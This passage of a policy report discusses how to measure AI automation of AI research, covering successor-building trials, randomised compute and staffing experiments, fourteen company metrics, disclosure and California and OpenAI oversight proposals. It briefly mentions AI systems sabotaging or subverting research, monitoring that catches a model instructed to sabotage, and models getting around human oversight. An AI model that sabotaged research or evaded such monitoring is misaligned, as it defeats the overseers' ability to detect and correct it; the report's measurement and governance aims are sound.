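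| Progress accelerates by itself | Gains come faster over several generations with staff and chips fixed | Gains slow down once staff and chips stop growing | More chips, a one-off jump or a temporary spurt | The company; outsiders only roughly |
| Capability becomes infinite by a fixed date | Generation times shrink towards zero, which would be weak support | Some step in each generation has a minimum length | A curve that fits past data and happens to reach infinity | Nobody directly |

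No finite amount of data could confirm the infinite case. For deployment and governance, the evidence depends on what companies let AI do. For example, a company that never lets AI approve a release can't learn from its own releases whether AI could have done it well.

### An end-to-end successor trial

The most direct test would be to give an AI system what a company has at the start of a development cycle and see whether it can produce a better model without help. The company and an outside auditor would first agree on the starting model, code, data, computing budget and deadline, and on hidden tests for the successor that include real research work as well as benchmarks. The system would then choose a direction, run small experiments, prepare data, train the model, and decide whether the result was fit to use. For comparison, a team of people with AI assistants would get the same budget.

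Software would log every human input, including instructions, corrections, approvals and repairs. The log should separate physical upkeep, information and permission, because replacing a broken chip contributes nothing to the design, while mentioning that a data set is unreliable may save the project. Staff could stop the trial for safety at any time, and the auditor would record any such stop.

A failed trial would still be useful, because its log would show where the agents got stuck. A successful trial would need to be repeated, since one success could be luck. Companies should also register each trial before it begins, so that they can't publish only the successes.

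The main difficulty is that a full-scale trial could be dangerous. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes for OpenAI that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely. Anyone who accepts this would have to begin with models well below the frontier. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring some tests of automated research systems to run on isolated networks. Both precautions make sense, but a success under them would be weaker evidence of what AI could do at full scale with normal access.

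### Taking people out one step at a time

The number of entries in the log wouldn't show how much the help mattered. A single short entry, such as "Drop this approach", could save a month of work. A company could measure the value of each kind of help by withholding it and seeing how much worse the successor turns out.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system with full human help produces a model 10 points better than the last. Removing either human debugging or human checks on the data reduces the gain to 9 points, so each seems almost unnecessary on its own. Removing both reduces it to 4, because the debuggers had been catching bad data and the data checkers had been catching bugs. The company therefore also has to test the system without several kinds of help at once, and finally without any.

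Approvals need a different method, since removing safety checks as an experiment would be reckless. Staff could keep the power to stop the project but otherwise write down their advice and seal it instead of giving it to the agents. Afterwards, the auditor could compare the sealed advice with what the agents did. If the agents usually made the same choices, or made different ones that turned out better, the company probably kept the human step by preference. If the agents regularly missed problems that staff had spotted, the step was useful.

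### Several generations on the same chips

To show that progress would accelerate, an automated team would have to build several generations of models with its staff and total computing power held constant. Even a perfect successor trial wouldn't be enough. Progress would be speeding up if the models' efficiency doubled after six months, again after five and again after four. It would be slowing if the doublings took six, eight and eleven months. A swapped-improver test could show whether the later models were better at research.

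A company is unlikely to freeze all its hardware for more than a year while its rivals keep buying. It could set aside a fixed share for one team, but that team would also have to avoid using discoveries made elsewhere in the company. Otherwise outside inputs would still be growing, though less visibly. Using smaller models would make each generation quicker but would miss any methods that help only at large scale.

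Such a trial, run on fixed chips, would measure directly how much harder each improvement was than the last. It would remove the assumption of steady growth, one of the weakest in the growth models. Cunningham and colleagues rely on that assumption to estimate the return to research, and they list measuring the return without it as future work. The trial still couldn't rule out a temporary growth spurt, so each further generation would add information.

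### Randomising researchers and compute

A trial on a fixed set of chips shows whether progress accelerates, but not why it does or doesn't. If progress slows, the agents may have run out of good ideas, or they may have been waiting for experiments to finish. Past data can't easily separate these explanations because companies have increased their staff and computing power together. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two versions of their model to the same data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and got divergent results.

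The same historical data can imply an explosion or a slowdown, depending on how well labour can replace compute. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, which suggest an explosion after full automation. In a technical appendix, they also consider the case where research needs compute as well as labour, and guess that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending. Under a standard assumption, adding labour alone then produces only a third of the response that adding both would. Dividing their estimates by three gives values between 0.4 and about 0.6, all well below the threshold of 1.

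Ho and Whitfill propose randomly giving researchers different computing budgets and measuring how much each improves the software. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying both researchers and compute. In the simplest design, some teams would get their usual resources, some twice the researchers, some twice the compute, and some twice of both. Here are three invented sets of results, with the usual team's progress set at 10:

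| How the inputs combine | Twice the researchers | Twice the compute | Twice both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers can largely replace compute | 18 | 12 | 20 |
| Each helps, with diminishing returns | 13 | 16 | 20 |
| Each is nearly useless without the other | 10.5 | 11 | 20 |

The top row would be evidence for a software-driven explosion, because a company could add millions of AI researchers without adding chips. The bottom row would be strong evidence against one. The middle row is harder to interpret, because each doubling of researchers might add less than the one before.

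Randomising matters because managers normally give more resources to the projects they find most promising, and those projects might have done better anyway. But small differences would still be hard to detect, because a company has few research teams, the teams share ideas, and the value of some discoveries takes months to become clear.

Cunningham and colleagues recognise that the full experiment would be expensive, and they suggest using AI labour instead of human labour. This may even improve the experiment, because a company can give a team a hundred times as many agents but could never hire a hundred times as many people. An explosion would involve increases of that size, and testing a doubling would reveal little about their effects. The cheapest substitute they propose is a survey asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute,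 or both. Managers know a lot about their own bottlenecks, but self-reports have been wrong before, so the survey is mainly useful for planning the experiment.

Ho and Whitfill also want to train models with combinations of old and new algorithms and data, to learn how much past progress came from better data. They also want to test whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones. Only a few organisations can afford to run the second test at frontier scale, and Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle the debate completely.

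### Fourteen measurements inside companies

While these trials remain proposals, companies can learn a lot from cheaper tests and ordinary records. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics to track the share of AI research done by AI, how fast AI is improving, and whether people can still oversee the work.

Five of the metrics come from experiments. Companies would test AI on research tasks and compare AI working alone with people working alone and with mixed teams. A finding that people add nothing to what AI achieves alone would be more informative than a high AI score. Companies would also measure how much less compute they need each year to reach a given level of performance. This tracks the pace of progress but can miss a ceiling, because the compute needed to score 50 per cent on a benchmark might fall every year while the best possible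 score stays at 75. The other two experiments, on oversight, measure how often models misbehave in tests and how often a company's monitoring catches a model that testers have told to sabotage research.

Two metrics use surveys. Companies already use one, asking staff how much AI speeds up each kind of task. The other, which would be far more revealing, would have managers record, whenever they approved a training run or a release, whether AI had proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that they adopted almost unchanged. These records would expose a company whose directors formally make every decision but always follow the model's advice. Staff might understate AI's role, though, to protect their own reputations.

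A company could also measure three things in its daily operations: how researchers spend their time, how often AI's work turns out to be defective, and how often AI systems try to subvert real research. If researchers stop designing experiments and spend their days checking ones that AI designed, that is good evidence that the work has changed. To estimate the defect rate, the company could track a random sample of AI's code and analyses, recording what kind of human review each received and when anyone found a fault. But people may be worse at noticing AI's mistakes than each other's, which would make AI's work look better than it is.

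The last four metrics come from organisational records:

- the number of researchers and how widely their performance varies
- how the company divides its compute between training, experiments, running research agents and serving customers
- the share of research spending that goes on compute
- which actions AI may take without human approval

Growing staff numbers are weak evidence that full automation of research is far off. People can become more valuable just before full automation, because AI multiplies the output of anyone who can still do something it can't, so a company might keep hiring right up to that point. A rising share of spending on compute is ambiguous too. If a company spends $3 billion of its $4 billion research budget on compute and then buys another $2 billion of chips for a larger training run, the share rises from 75 to 83 per cent without AI replacing anyone. Data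 on how the company divides its compute would show whether the new chips were running research agents.

The list of permissions is probably the best evidence about who controls training and release. A company that allowed AI to start a large training run without human approval would have to include that permission in the list. The list could still mislead in either direction, since staff might grant exceptions freely or approve every request without reading it.

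Companies will be most willing to share the least informative metrics. Chan, Padarath and colleagues rate test results and productivity surveys as low in sensitivity, and rate the use of AI in major decisions and how compute is allocated as high. They suggest that governments collect the more sensitive metrics confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals. These totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide one company pulling far ahead of the rest, which is how an intelligence explosion might begin.

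Most of the metrics also lag behind events. If AI does everything except choose the research direction, they may show very high automation but little acceleration. When AI learns to choose the direction too, the metrics may barely move even though progress speeds up dramatically. This is another reason to remove human help step by step in a trial, which could show how close AI is to choosing the direction itself.

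### The missing numbers in the growth models

Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for data that would replace the guesses in their equations. They consider the biggest unknowns to be how fast algorithms improve inside companies, how research budgets divide between inputs, and how much AI directly contributes, for example the share of technical advances it produces. Their main requests are:

| Data from companies | What it would pin down | What is public |
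|---|---|---|
| Training compute for models since 2024 | Growth in algorithmic efficiency, which helps set the return to research | Estimates from threefold to tenfold a year |
| Spending on staff, experiments and running research agents | Growth in research effort, and how much each input matters | Rough estimates for staff and experiments, none for agents |
| Results from teams with randomised staff and compute | How well labour can replace compute | Inconclusive estimates |
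| Controlled trials of more capable models | Research effort gained per ECI point | Mostly surveys |
| AI's results on real training problems at different budgets | What AI contributes by itself | Mixed benchmark results |
| Algorithmic gains measured at several scales | How much better algorithms raise capability | An estimate that ignores differences of scale |
| Revenue, and how better models affect the cost of raising money | The strength of the economic loop | Some revenue figures |

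Budgets are useful because, by a standard result in economics, a company that gets the most research for its money spends a share of its budget on each input equal to that input's elasticity. For example, if research agents take 20 per cent of the budget, running 1 per cent more of them adds 0.2 per cent to research effort. If the company spends badly, the shares at least show how much its managers believe each input contributes.

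The unpublished figure for spending on agents could change the conclusion. Suppose that in one year a company doubles its staff, triples its compute for experiments and runs a hundred times as many agents. These numbers are invented, but agent use has been growing that fast. If 35 per cent of the budget goes to staff, 60 per cent to experiments and 5 per cent to agents, total research effort roughly triples. If the shares are 30, 50 and 20 per cent, it rises more than fivefold. Tripling algorithmic efficiency in both cases would give a return to research of 0.97 in the first and 0.65 in the second. For acceleration to sustain itself, each ECI point would have to add about 16 per cent to research effort in the first case and about 23 per cent in the second. Both thresholds are approximate because the formula assumes steady growth.

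The most direct test of acceleration would be a controlled trial of what better models add to research. Existing estimates, based on staff self-reports, put the gain at about 9 per cent per ECI point, against a threshold of roughly 15. A company could randomly give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare their progress over a few months. If the gain per point rose with each new generation and passed the threshold, that would be much stronger evidence of acceleration than the number of lines of code merged.

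### What silence is worth

No company has announced an AI system that built its successor alone. How much this counts against the claim depends on how likely a company would be to announce one. In the invented example, a successful small-scale trial was 50 per cent likely if the claim was true and 5 per cent likely if it was false. If companies always published such results, hearing nothing would lower confidence in the claim from 20 per cent to about 12 per cent. If they published only one success in five, hearing nothing would be 90 per cent likely if the claim was true and 99 per cent likely if it was false, so confidence would fall only to about 18.5 per cent.

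*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that competition may lead AI companies to release less to the public. One person involved in OpenAI's September data release warned that "by default" only a few laboratories would see recursive self-improvement happen, and asked other companies to publish as well.

The absence of any visible intelligence explosion is decent evidence that none has been going on for long, but very weak evidence that no company has automated most of its research. A company could probably hide one automated training run for a few months. Hiding a year in which its models made a decade's worth of progress would be much harder, because staff talk, customers notice better products, and rivals watch for unexplained gains. The company could delay discovery by withholding its best models, but it would then give up the revenue from them.

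Anthropic's redaction of much of the evidence behind METR's November assessment is also almost no evidence for or against the claim. A company would want to keep its algorithms and plans from competitors whether AI was transforming its research or only helping a little.

Companies could disclose more and still protect their secrets by publishing ranges instead of exact figures, or by releasing numbers after a delay. They could also let an auditor publicly answer questions agreed in advance, such as whether any large training run that quarter had finished without human help. Companies then couldn't drop the questions with awkward answers.

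### What the law already requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. These include the risk of a model getting around human oversight, so the law applies to AI research inside companies. But it doesn't require companies to report how much of that research AI does. A company could comply fully without disclosing enough to fill in any row of the table of missing data.

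In their paper on intelligence explosions, Chan and colleagues note that even the rules that cover such research don't specify what to measure. They want reports on the bottlenecks to progress, the share of research contributions from AI, the pace of algorithmic improvement, and incidents involving internal systems.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) traces the gaps to rules written for ordinary products. These rules assume that a company finishes developing a product before anyone uses it and that the risk begins when it reaches the market. A model that helps build its successor fits neither assumption. It may change repeatedly while in use, and the rules often leave it unclear which changes require a new assessment. Regulators also get little outside information, because internal use involves no customers and prompts no public complaints. They may still be able to use some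 existing powers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* examines more than 20 legal texts for wording that could be interpreted to cover internal use.

When a law requires a safety plan, someone still has to check that the company follows it. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay from February 2026, criticises state laws for having no way to verify this in advance, and compares the problem to financial reporting. Investors trust a company's accounts partly because outside auditors examine them. California is still working out how to implement SB 53, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the state's choices will affect AI rules elsewhere.

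### OpenAI's proposal for mandatory tracking

If companies had to report the same figures every quarter, their reports would be better evidence than voluntary ones, because the public would also see the figures stall or fall. OpenAI called for a legal duty of this kind in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint published in June 2026. Companies would describe in public reports how they track progress towards recursive self-improvement, and outside auditors would check each year whether the companies follow the safety rules. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests frontier models, would develop measures of self-improvement. Companies would share their figures with CAISI, and CAISI-certified assessors would check them periodically.

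The periodic checks matter most for successor-building. The blueprint would also require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release, but by then a company may have been using a model in its own research for months. The proposed duty to report safety incidents covers only deployed models. In September, Lehane called for companies to notify organisations whose systems a model breaks into during development or testing, which would cover some incidents before release.

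The proposal would give the government more information, but companies would still decide what to release, and they could go ahead without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline for an evaluation. They could also redact public reports to protect security and trade secrets. Almost any useful figure about AI research could be a trade secret, so the value of the public reports would depend on who had the final say over redactions, which the blueprint doesn't settle.

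A critique from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the blueprint presents a sequence of steps as if it were a list of obligations. The blueprint's most important requirements depend on other things being in place first. For example, if a law took effect tomorrow requiring companies to report on AI self-improvement, each would probably use the measure it preferred. CAISI would need the staff and access to develop common measures before the reports could mean much.

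### Outside auditors

California has begun to build a system for checking companies' claims. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). One sets the criteria for designating those organisations. The other requires the state to open the registry by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits that law covers. OpenAI supported both laws. A software trade association opposed them, arguing that California would create its own standards while national and international ones were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

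The registry's deadline is January 1, 2029, one day after the date by which Clark thinks AI will probably be able to build its own successor. The laws define an audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company followed its safety plan without asking how much of the company's research was done by AI. California would have to require companies to measure that share in order to learn it.

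Chan and colleagues suggest going further for the most advanced companies by having independent assessors test systems before internal use or placing auditors on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations inspectors at nuclear plants. An inspector at an AI company could watch a successor trial, read the full log of human inputs, and notice work that never appears in a quarterly report. Inspectors who spend years inside a company can grow too close to it, so a regulator would need to rotate them and pay them itself. It would also have to let them publish their conclusions without the company's permission.
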